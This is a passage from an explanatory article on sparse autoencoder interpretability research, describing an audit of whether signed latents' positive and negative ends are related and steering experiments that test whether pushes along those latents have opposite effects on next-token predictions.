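One of the rare exceptions had concrete, countable nouns at one end and abstract plural nouns at the other. A latent that the researchers had chosen earlier as an illustration is more typical. It was positive in sentences about education-reform groups and negative in passages about media owned by Rupert Murdoch. A reader could name each end, but no single scale connects them.

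The judges were language models, so the audit doesn't directly measure what people would understand. They agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Both correctly identified all four clear opposites among the test items, but they judged only 75 percent of the same-end items to be related, so the 64 percent figure may overstate how many latents have unrelated ends. Many latents were also hard to interpret. Both judges found both ends at least partly interpretable in only 36 percent of the signed latents.

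Training can pair unrelated features because the amount lost by combining two features depends on the angle between them, not on their meaning. Suppose two features never occur together, are equally important and have directions with a cosine of c, where c is zero or negative. The best single signed latent loses a fraction (1 + c)/2 of their strength, measured by squared length. Exact opposites lose nothing, features with a cosine of −0.8 lose 10 percent, and features at right angles lose half. If a language model stores two unrelated features in nearly opposite directions, a signed SAE can therefore combine them with little loss.

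The audit therefore weakens the case that signed latents reunite concepts that non-negative SAEs split. The audited AbsTopK SAEs had fewer active latents per token than most in the original paper, so latents like the "man" and "woman" one may be more common in that paper's SAEs. But in the AbsTopK SAEs that Wieciech and colleagues trained on MLP outputs and residual streams, almost every latent used both signs. If the positive and negative ends of most of these latents are unrelated, a reader needs two descriptions for each such latent, so halving the number of latents doesn't halve the work of understanding them.

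### One direction with opposite effects

The same 150 latents looked much more like signed axes when Wieciech and colleagues changed the latents' coefficients. For each of the 146 latents they could evaluate, they took 12 new passages in which the latent was active, set its coefficient to each of seven values from strongly negative to strongly positive, and measured how the probability of every possible next token changed.

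They then calculated the correlation between the changes at the two extremes and reversed its sign to get a score. For example, if a positive push changes the log probabilities of three words by (2, −1, −1) and a negative push changes them by (−2, 1, 1), the correlation is −1 and the score is 1. A score of −1 means that both pushes have the same pattern of effects.

| What the researchers changed | Score |
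|---|---|
| Sign-Aware Gated SAE latents | 0.83 on average, from 0.52 to 0.97 by site |
| AbsTopK latents | 0.83 to 0.99 |
| Random directions, with changes of the same size | −0.49 to −0.35 |
| Nearly opposite pairs from Gated SAEs | −0.71 to −0.38 |

Positive and negative pushes along one signed latent usually had opposite effects. Along random directions, both pushes mainly damaged the model's predictions in similar ways. The Gated pairs also did not behave like two ends of one axis.

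These results are compatible with the audit because the audit concerns which texts activate a latent, while the intervention concerns how the latent's direction affects the next word's probabilities. Suppose a latent is positive in legal texts and negative in recipes. Law and cooking are not opposites, but a positive push might make "court" more likely and "oven" less likely, and a negative push might do the reverse.

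The test also favours single latents over pairs. Positive and negative changes to one latent move the activation in exactly opposite directions along a line, and a smooth network responds to small enough moves of this kind in nearly opposite ways. Two latents from a Gated SAE lie on one line only if their directions are exactly opposite. Random directions scored low, so moving along one line doesn't guarantee a high score at the sizes tested, and the learned directions do have unusually consistent effects.

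Wieciech and colleagues attribute the high scores to signed coefficients because AbsTopK also scored well. They do not report pushing a single ordinary Gated latent in both directions, including below zero, which would test this most directly. If that latent also scored around 0.8, the opposite effects would be a property of learned directions in general, and a non-negative SAE could provide the same control.
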